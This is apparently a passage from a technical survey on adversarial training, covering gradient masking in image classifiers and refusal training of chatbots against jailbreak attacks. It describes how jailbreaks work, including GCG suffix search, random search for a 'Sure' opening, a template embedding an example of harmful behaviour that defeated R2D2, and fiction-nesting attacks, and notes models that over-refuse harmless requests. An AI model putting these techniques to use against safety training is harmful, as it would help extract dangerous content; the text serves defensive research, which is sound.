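Masking can also be built into a defence from the start. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradients that the defence's own design made useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, using only attacks from the set that each defence was said to withstand. They distinguished three causes of these useless gradients.

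**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The encoding's developers designed an attack for encoded images, trained the network against seven steps of it and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence by keeping the real encoding when they ran the network but replacing it with a smooth ramp when they computed gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%.

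**Random gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they process an image. One such defence switches off a random selection of neurons, so a gradient computed for one selection is a poor guide to the next. Averaging ten gradients at each step of the attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the image through a very long computation. PixelDefend cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, and its developers thought that differentiating through the clean-up was impractical. Athalye and colleagues used a simple approximation of the clean-up step to compute gradients, and their attack cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

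Mądry and colleagues' PGD training was one of the two defences that showed no sign of masking, and it kept 47% accuracy. The network with thermometer encoding did much worse, even though its developers had also used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak inner attack, because the network had never been trained against anything like the stronger attack they used.

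### The collapse of one-step training

The standard one-step attack on images, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. Robey and colleagues included an FGSM-trained network in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Its accuracy at two points in the run was as follows.

| Checkpoint | Unaltered images | FGSM | 10-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
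|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best, chosen by early stopping | 81.96% | 94.26% | 42.64% | 41.56% |
| Last | 75.43% | 94.22% | 1.49% | 0.00% |

By the end, the network resisted the attack it had trained against and nothing stronger. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

A developer could notice the warning sign in the last row without running a stronger attack. The attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged, so the true worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the 75.43% measured on unchanged images. Accuracy under FGSM is 18.8 points higher, so the attack must have corrected the network's answer on at least 18.8% of the images.

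Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, and its single step produces a simple, predictable pattern from which the network can learn to infer the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a related explanation, that the network overfits to the perturbation as if it were a backdoor trigger.

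This warning sign is useful but crude. Robey and colleagues' best checkpoint shows it but still kept 41.56% accuracy under Auto-PGD. Kurakin and colleagues' own classifier didn't show it, because the training attack didn't use the correct label, yet the multi-step attack defeated the classifier almost completely.

#### Why one step stops being enough

FGSM is exact when the loss is linear across the attack set. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures how close a network's loss is to linear using gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the attack set around it. Gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated.

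In their CIFAR-10 run, FGSM was a nearly perfect inner attack for more than 20 epochs, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. The collapse came around epoch 23 and made FGSM useless within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05.

The loss had started to bend sharply inside the attack set, so the slope at the image no longer indicated where the loss peaked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced this to one filter in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters. After the collapse, that filter had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small amounts of noise. Setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They couldn't trace the problem to individual filters in deep networks.

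*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines why training doesn't recover after the attack fails. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which changes more slowly and was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The outer step uses only the training loss, so nothing pulled the weights back toward the robust network.

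Pan did find some warning before robustness fell. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the cosine similarity between the directions chosen by the training attack and by PGD dropped from 0.79 to 0.32. A check once per epoch would usually miss this. A weak multi-step test would be worse than no test, because accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse.

### Keeping a cheap attack honest

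Using more steps in the inner attack makes collapse less likely, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD also collapsed when they allowed larger pixel changes. Much of the research has instead focused on keeping one-step training from collapsing, because it takes far less computation.

An early fix was to start FGSM from a random point. Eric Wong and colleagues, who proposed it, suspected that it worked by exposing the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD forced to move every pixel value by exactly the maximum amount, which removes most of the variety. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.6% and 50.5%). They argue that the random start helps by making the average change smaller. With the recommended settings and a limit of 8, the average change is about the same size as a plain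 FGSM step of 7. Under a strong PGD attack, training with a plain step of 7 gave 45.4% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a plain step of 8.

A smaller change stays closer to the region where the loss is roughly linear, as in the theory of small attack sets, so a random start only postpones the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest limit at which FGSM training worked from 6 to 9, but at 10 the network again had 0% accuracy under PGD.

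Their own method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for bending to the training loss:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random change from the attack set. This prevented collapse even at a limit of 32 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, because the outer step has to differentiate through a gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) found a cheaper version. Aligning the network's logits instead of its gradients halved the training time and worked better, and simply adding noise to the images also prevented collapse by keeping the loss closer to linear. Other methods adjust the attack itself. *SORA* (2026) describes one that sets a separate step size for each image.

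Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty methods using the same network, training schedule and data. They kept the checkpoint from each run that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 |
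| NuAT (one step, consistent outputs) | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| LIET (one step, label information removed) | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 |

With the right safeguards, training with a one-step inner attack came within half a percentage point of the accuracy of multi-step training in less than half the time. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, LIET did similarly well, with 26.6% accuracy against 26.9% for PGD, but NuAT reached only 14.4%. A safeguard that works on one task may not keep a weak attack useful on another.

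Pan's remedy keeps the inner attack weak but uses a stronger one to check for collapse. After each epoch, the developer runs 10-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its previous best, training resets the weights to their running average and continues. The one-step method that Pan built for this purpose collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the check and in none with it. With the check, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. The reset doesn't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually drift too.

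Tramèr and colleagues removed the incentive more directly by taking some of the training attacks from other networks with fixed weights, so the network in training can't weaken them. But these attacks don't adapt to that network's weaknesses, and the accompanying theorem covers only future attacks that are also made without access to the network and aren't much stronger than those used in training.

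### Masking through confidence

A classifier can also mislead an attack if its confidence is far too high or far too low. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* studied this in language models that classify short texts, for instance by labelling film reviews positive or negative. The attacks change words or characters and use the model's probabilities to judge which changes help.

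Suppose the correct class leads by 4 in logits, which gives it a probability of 0.982. A word swap that cuts the lead to 3 lowers the probability to 0.953, so the attack keeps the swap and builds on it. Multiplying all logits by 100 makes the leads 400 and 300, and a computer rounds both probabilities to 1. The model's answers don't change, but the attack can't distinguish a helpful swap from a useless one.

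An attacker who can see the logits can undo this by dividing them by a constant, the temperature. They choose either a temperature that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on ordinary examples or one at which the attack works best. They use the adjusted model only to search for altered text, which they then give to the original model. The table gives accuracy on film reviews under an attack that changes individual characters.

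| Model | Temperature left alone | Temperature corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.1% | – |
| Same model, made overconfident | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Same model, made underconfident | 32.2% | 22.0% |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD on embeddings, normalized gradients | 67.0% | 25.7% |

The last two rows show that this can happen by accident. Danskin's Descent Direction, a training method from Latorre and colleagues adapted here for text, appeared to make the model more than three times as robust. Almost all of that gain came from a step that rescales gradients during training and happens to make the model extremely confident. Adding the same step to PGD training had the same effect. After correction, PGD training still beat ordinary training by about 5 points, and this advantage seems to be real.

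Training at a very high temperature can also improve robustness. It pushes the model to separate the classes more widely, and it raised accuracy under the character attack from 21.1% to 35.2%, both measured after correction.

### What the tests for masking can rule out

Athalye and colleagues consider it a sign of masking when one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, when attacks without access to the gradients beat attacks that have it, or when random guessing finds failures that gradient attacks miss. It is also a sign of masking if allowing larger changes doesn't make an attack more successful, or if an attack allowed unlimited changes doesn't always succeed. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) adds a check that a developer can run during training, which is to compare the average losses under PGD and FGSM. The difference stays small in PGD training and becomes large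 when FGSM training masks the model's gradients.

A positive result from these tests is much more informative than a negative one.

| Test | Result that suggests masking | What can remain hidden after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Accuracy keeps falling | Failures in regions where gradients are zero or wrong |
| Random restarts | New starting points find many more failures | Failures that few or no starting points lead to |
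| Attack without gradients | It beats the gradient attack | Failures too rare for the search to find, or hidden by extreme confidence |
| Transfer from other models | Borrowed attacks beat the model's own | Failures that other models don't share |
| Unlimited changes | Some attacks still fail | Masking close to the original input |

Running the attack for more steps exposes the simplest cases of gradient masking. Ten steps were enough against Robey and colleagues' collapsed network, and 40 steps found nothing more. But if the computed gradient is exactly zero, the attack doesn't move even after a thousand steps. Restarts help when the misleading region is small, as in the example with the dip, but not when the gradient is zero everywhere.

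Gradient-free attacks avoid that problem, but many still depend on the model's scores. In the study of miscalibration, a word-swapping attack that used only the model's inputs and predictions also did worse against the overconfident model, whose accuracy under the attack rose from 31.4% to 37.7%. Pure random sampling doesn't depend on scores in this way, but it rarely finds anything in a space with thousands of dimensions.

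Attacks transferred from another network are good at revealing masking but poor at measuring its extent. Against thermometer encoding, they reduced accuracy to 67%, which showed that the claimed 80% was wrong, but the real figure was 30% or lower. They also exposed only part of the false robustness in the overconfident text classifiers.

The test with unlimited changes is mainly a check for bugs. If an attacker may replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and the attack still fails, something is wrong with the attack. Success with unlimited changes is weak evidence that the gradients are also useful within a limit of 8.

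Even ten-step PGD, which many researchers use to choose checkpoints, can miss a collapse. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes ELLE, a one-step method that encourages a linear loss. Over three runs, ELLE averaged 50.7% under 10-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3. With only three runs, every run must have scored at least 45% under 10-step PGD, and at least one must have scored below 18% under AutoAttack. ELLE still averaged 47.2% under 50-step PGD.

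An attack can also get around masking by targeting a different part of the network. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features*, attached small classifiers to a network's intermediate layers and used their losses to guide the search. The resulting images often fooled the full network, even in several published models that had reported high robustness to PGD. A defence may therefore pass many tests that all follow the gradient of the final output and still fail when the search follows a different gradient. Only an exact solver, like the one Tjeng and colleagues used on small networks, can rule out such a failure for a given image and attack set.

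Masking is harder to diagnose in chatbots, because attacks with and without gradients usually search different attack sets. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' tests, a gradient-free attack that rewrites the request succeeded far more often than GCG. On an image classifier with a fixed limit on pixel changes, that result would be strong evidence of masking. On a chatbot, it could equally be a coverage gap, since the rewriting attack can change every word and GCG changes only a suffix. To tell which, a developer could run a gradient-free search over the same suffixes, or try suffixes that GCG found on other models. If either succeeds much more often than running GCG on the model itself, the model's gradients are probably misleading.

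## Refusal training against attacks written in text

Searching for attacks on prompts takes a lot of compute because the search has to replace whole tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes and about 640,000 ways to change one token of a given suffix. The gradient measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in a token's vector. Replacing the token is a much larger change, so the gradient predicts its effect unreliably, and GCG has to test its shortlisted swaps by running the model on them.

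GCG usually takes about 500 steps per attack and tests 512 candidates at each step, for a total of about 256,000 model queries per harmful request. Nearly all of the compute goes to checking candidates. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which uses a lighter version with 128 candidates per step, estimates that computing the gradient takes only about 2% of the compute in each step on a large model.

Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes per GCG attack on models with 7 billion parameters, using one A100 GPU. At that speed, a short training run of 500 outer steps with 8 fresh attacks each would take about 1,300 GPU-hours for the search alone. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (July 2026), He, Lin and colleagues still called it computationally infeasible to scale adversarial training to modern LLMs, partly because of this search. Training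 on text attacks therefore requires a method that uses less compute than a full GCG run.

### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues' method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves most of the cost by continuing old attacks instead of starting new ones. It keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with its own suffix and a target opening for the harmful answer. Each training step has three parts:

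1. Draw 8 requests from the pool at random.
2. Run 5 GCG steps on each of their suffixes against the current model, and keep the new suffixes in the pool.
3. Update the model's weights against these 8 attacks.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The training loss has one term that makes the target opening less likely, one that makes a fixed refusal more likely, and one for ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. The first term is the opposite of GCG's objective, so this part of the training is a min-max problem.

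R2D2's inner attack is much weaker than standard GCG. A run of 500 model updates includes 20,000 GCG steps spread over about 500 suffixes, counting resets, so each suffix gets about 40 steps on average, compared with 500 in standard GCG. About 22 updates also pass before the same suffix is optimized again, and the model changes in the meantime. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, about a tenth of the GPU time that fresh attacks would have needed.

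This was enough to stop most full-strength GCG attacks. They succeeded 5.9% of the time against a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. R2D2 also lowered the success rate of every other attack that Mazeika and colleagues tried, compared with Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without R2D2. But it helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request after reading the target's answers, still succeeded 48% of the time. TAP, a version of PAIR that adds a tree search, succeeded 61% of the time.

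The trained model also refused too much. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. They found that the model often declined them, so it had partly learned to refuse a style of request. Earlier evaluations had missed this because they used the chat format when testing safety but not when testing usefulness.

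#### The prompt that defeated it

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) combines a hand-written prompt template with a random search over suffixes. The search starts from a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a target word, usually "Sure". It uses no gradients and runs for up to 10,000 iterations. For harder requests, the search can start from a suffix that worked on an easier one, a technique called self-transfer.

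The standard template used by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which gives the model a list of rules about how to begin its answer and which words to avoid, did poorly against R2D2. They reasoned that R2D2 had taught the model to refuse one structure, a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a template that contains an example of harmful behaviour for the model to imitate. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer the highest score.

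| Attack | Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard template alone | 0% | 8% |
| Standard template, random search, self-transfer | 100% | 12% |
| Template with example alone | – | 90% |
| Template with example, random search | – | 100% |

The template with the example succeeded on 45 of the 50 requests before any search began. More GCG steps in training would not have found this attack, because a short suffix has no room for such an example.

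The other rows suggest that the search gap was small. Random search with self-transfer raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on Llama 2, but only from 8% to 12% on R2D2. If R2D2 had only made the model's gradients misleading, a search that doesn't use gradients should have done much better. The test isn't perfect, because the suffixes sat inside a template. An objective gap could also remain, because GCG and the random search both aimed for an affirmative opening. Still, 40 GCG steps per suffix seem to have produced real resistance to suffixes.

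The winning template was less effective on models such as Llama 2, so an evaluator with a fixed list of the best-known attacks might never have tried it. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that even a large suite of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness.

### Training on short suffixes

A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom, but searching for one takes more compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on suffixes whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to resist suffixes of length $M$.

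Their theorem is about a transformer with one layer of linear attention that solves regression problems, a much simpler system than a chatbot. Its prompt contains $N$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ of dimension $d$ with the label $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and a new vector whose label the model must predict. The rule $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples. The attacker adds a suffix of $M$ more examples and may move each of their vectors by up to $\varepsilon$.

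Suppose the developer trains with suffixes of length $M_{\text{train}}$ and the attacker later uses length $M_{\text{test}}$. The theorem assumes that neither length exceeds the order of $N$, that $\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt d$, and that training starts from a particular kind of initial weights and runs until it converges. Training also minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss itself. The expected squared error under the best attack is then at most

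$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right).$$

The bound depends on the suffix lengths only through the fourth power of the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker lengthens the test suffix from 25 examples to 100, the developer can keep the bound unchanged by lengthening the training suffix from 5 to 10.

But the bound can stay unchanged and still be high. With $M_{\text{train}}$ proportional to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, the last term is of order $N^2$. Reducing it to a constant requires training suffixes with length of order $\sqrt{N M_{\text{test}}}$. Since the theorem assumes that the attack's length is at most of order $N$, these suffixes would have to be about as long as the attack or longer. The theorem therefore supports the square-root relation as a scaling rule, but doesn't show that short suffixes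 guarantee safety.

The experiments on real chatbots are more encouraging. Fu and colleagues trained five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the test attack was also GCG, the success rate rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations don't show that the square root is the right form, since other ratios that rise with the attack length and fall with the training length would probably correlate as well. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment.

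The relation was less consistent for other suffix attacks. It appeared in only some of the models for BEAST and GCQ. It was mostly absent for another two because training had already pushed those attacks' success rates close to zero.

Fu and colleagues also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes, PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception hides the request inside layers of fiction. The table shows results for Vicuna-7B.

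| Suffix length in training | Training time | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84% | 76% |
| 5 tokens | 10.2 hours | 53% | 39% |
| 10 tokens | 11.3 hours | 48% | 15% |
| 20 tokens | 13.8 hours | 42% | 0% |
| 30 tokens | 16.0 hours | 50% | 0% |
| 50 tokens | 20.4 hours | 55% | 0% |

Training against suffixes of only 5 tokens also made the model more resistant to DeepInception and PAIR, which are very different kinds of attack. Somewhat longer suffixes were enough to stop DeepInception. Against PAIR, most of the benefit came with the first 5 tokens, and the longest suffixes did no better. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with PAIR's success rate falling from 71% to 20% after 5-token training and standing at 26% after 50-token training. Lengthening the suffixes made the inner attack stronger but did little to close the remaining gap against PAIR, because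 PAIR differs from suffix attacks in more than length.

Training on 20 tokens instead of 50 also takes only about a third less time, because every GCG step still has to run the model on all its candidates.

### Attackers that learn

A developer can train a language model to write attacks instead of searching for each one from scratch. Generating an attack then takes about as much compute as one chatbot answer, and the attacks can be almost anything the attacker model can write, not just suffixes. But the quality of the inner attack then depends on what that model has learned and whether it keeps learning.

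Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues use one model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. As attacker, the model rewrites a plain request. It is meant to make harmful requests stealthier while keeping their harmful intent, and to make benign requests look suspicious while keeping them harmless. The same model then answers the rewritten request as defender. In each role it first reasons in private, and the other role sees only the result.

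A judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, and whether the answer is harmful or a refusal, or both. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses them for doing the reverse. If each part is worth one point, the totals are as follows.

| Rewritten request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
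|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | 2 |
| Benign | Helpful | 2 | −2 |
| Benign | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while a perfect one averages 2. The attacker gets a further reward if its version of a harmful request is still harmful, or its version of a benign request is still benign. Both roles also get a reward for following the required format.

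#### Self-play compared with fixed attacks

To test whether the adaptive attacker helps, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders against a fixed set of attacks. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of adversarial prompts. Both kinds of training include ordinary fine-tuning to preserve the quality of the model's answers.

| Model and test prompts | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
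|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, "Do Anything Now" | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "Do Anything Now" | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play has a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. On the other two sets, training on fixed attacks worked about as well. Self-play also produced 50% more training examples, which alone could explain some of its lead. Most of the improvement over the original models came from training on any attacks, fixed or adaptive.

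Attacks that adapt to the trained model are a harder test. On Qwen2.5-7B, self-play reduced the success rate of PAIR from 30.5% to 18.5%. It reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, only from 88% to 80%.

#### An attacker that refuses to attack

The attacker and defender share the same weights, so every update that teaches the defender to refuse also changes the attacker. Liu and colleagues collected 3,000 to 5,000 rewritten requests for each model and counted how often the attacker refused to write an attack. The Qwen models refused less than 0.11% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27%.

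Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original Llama model, which refuses more readily than Qwen. That is probably part of the explanation, since *MAGIC* reports that a Llama model often declined to write attacks even before training. But Liu and colleagues also ran self-play on a version of Llama whose tendency to refuse had been removed. Before training, this version resisted only 1.4% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. After self-play, its attacker refused 7.21% of the time. This suggests that self-play itself taught the attacker to refuse, so the outer step was weakening the inner attack.

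Gradient masking has a similar effect, because a weight update can also make the attack fail without removing the weakness. The attacker's refusals are much easier to notice, since the developer can read them. Their effect on training depends on where they occur. If they are spread evenly, training has fewer attacks to learn from, but if the attacker mostly refuses the most dangerous requests, the defender gets the least practice with the requests it most needs to practice on.

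#### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for repeating whatever works. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender, then had GPT-4o sort its attacks into 35 known tactics. One tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story or context, accounted for 86.3% of them. Only about 60% of the rewritten requests matched the original in being harmful or benign, so the attacker often won by changing what was requested.

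With self-play, the defender learns to resist a common tactic, so the attacker benefits from trying another. The most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of self-play attacks. The effective number of tactics, calculated from entropy, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for the attacker with the fixed opponent. This is an improvement, but five of the 35 tactics still made up 99% of self-play attacks, so a defender trained this way has seen little of the other 30.

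*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds a memory to self-play. It stores cases in which the attacker failed to break through or the defender failed to refuse, and reuses them later in training. This could help prevent cycling, because old attacks stay in the training mix. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the other two roles, on the grounds that a fixed judge becomes unreliable over a long training run. A fixed judge creates an objective gap if the attacker learns to exploit its mistakes, but a judge that changes during training can develop new mistakes.

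#### Separate attackers

MAGIC gives the attacker and the defender separate weights, so the defender's updates can't make the attacker refuse. The attacker first trains on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models then take turns, each training while the other stays fixed. Some of the attacker's later prompts combined strategies in ways the examples had not, such as pairing role-play with translation into French.

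On one set of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 36.5% of the time before training, 25.5% after Liu and colleagues' self-play and 2.3% after MAGIC. But the judge that scored these answers had also supplied the reward in MAGIC's training. The next table is a fairer comparison because it uses GPT-4o as the judge and attacks aimed at each trained model. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, and AutoDAN-Turbo accumulates a library of strategies.

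| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | Self-play | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did better than self-play against all five attacks, including GCG, although MAGIC's attacker writes ordinary language and doesn't search for suffixes as GCG does. The strongest attack still succeeded more than half the time. X-Teaming, with ten attempts per request, succeeded on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%. The contest between MAGIC's attacker and defender levelled off during training, which its developers describe as reaching an equilibrium. If so, the defender reached it only with the attacker it trained against, and other attacks still often succeeded.

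MAGIC also varied the strength of the inner attacker. The table shows how often harmful requests in adversarial wording succeeded. It also shows how often the model answered harmless requests in adversarial wording and plainly worded harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Attacker in training | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless, adversarial wording | Harmless, plain wording |
|---|---|---|---|
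| No safety training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Untrained attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Trained attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker that keeps learning | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The model trained without an attacker refused half of all harmless requests in adversarial wording, probably because it treated the wording as a sign of danger. Training against an untrained attacker greatly reduced these refusals and also made the model safer, even though that attacker often refused to attack. Training against an attacker that kept learning made the model most willing to answer harmless requests in adversarial wording, but more than twice as many harmful requests succeeded as with the untrained attacker. The stronger attacker may have taught the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, or it may only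 have made the model more willing to answer everything. It is unclear which, because no version with a weaker attacker was tuned to refuse equally often.

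## Refusal training against perturbed embeddings and activations

A prompt's token embeddings are continuous, so an inner attack can run PGD on them and skip the slow search over tokens.

The attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request, then adjusts these vectors step by step to make a chosen harmful answer more likely. Xhonneux and colleagues use 10 steps and set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings. Each attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, whereas the five GCG steps that R2D2 runs on a suffix take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes.

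This attack is stronger than any text attack in that it can reach points no prompt produces and can adjust every token at once. But it is much weaker in how far it can change a request. Two vectors of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 average lengths apart, so a ball with a radius of 0.1 around one token will usually contain no other token. The attack therefore never gets near the same request in the past tense or inside a story, and it can't add tokens as a GCG suffix does.

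Training against the embedding attack is useful only if the resistance carries over to attacks in text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) looks for a theoretical reason why it should. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a comparison of only four models. In a more convincing experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on the same data without any attack, and it became no more robust.

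### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their basic method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. Let $x$ be a harmful request, $\hat y$ a harmful answer and $y$ a refusal. The inner attack solves

$$\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta),$$

and the outer step minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\big].$$

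The last term is ordinary training on harmless conversations $(x_u,y_u)$, without which the model may learn to refuse everything. The attacker's objective involves only the harmful answer, while the defender's loss also includes the refusal, so strictly speaking this is a bilevel problem, but the outer step treats $\delta^*$ as fixed.

The first term has no lower limit. Even after the harmful answer is practically impossible, training can keep lowering the loss by making that answer less likely still, which makes the model worse at everything else. CAT therefore almost stops optimizing each of the two adversarial terms once that term passes a cut-off.

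CAPO, the preference-based version, deals with this differently. It measures how far training has shifted the model toward refusing under attack, compared with the original model $p_0$ without an attack:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

The loss is $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$. With $\beta=0.25$, for example, the target is $h=2$, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should be about 7.4 times their original value. Going past the target raises the loss again, so training doesn't push the model to refuse ever more strongly, and CAPO needs no harmless conversations. A smaller $\beta$ or a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the model more robust but less useful.

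A full CAPO run takes about 1/300 as many forward and backward passes as R2D2. The practical saving is smaller, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many a GPU can run in parallel. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

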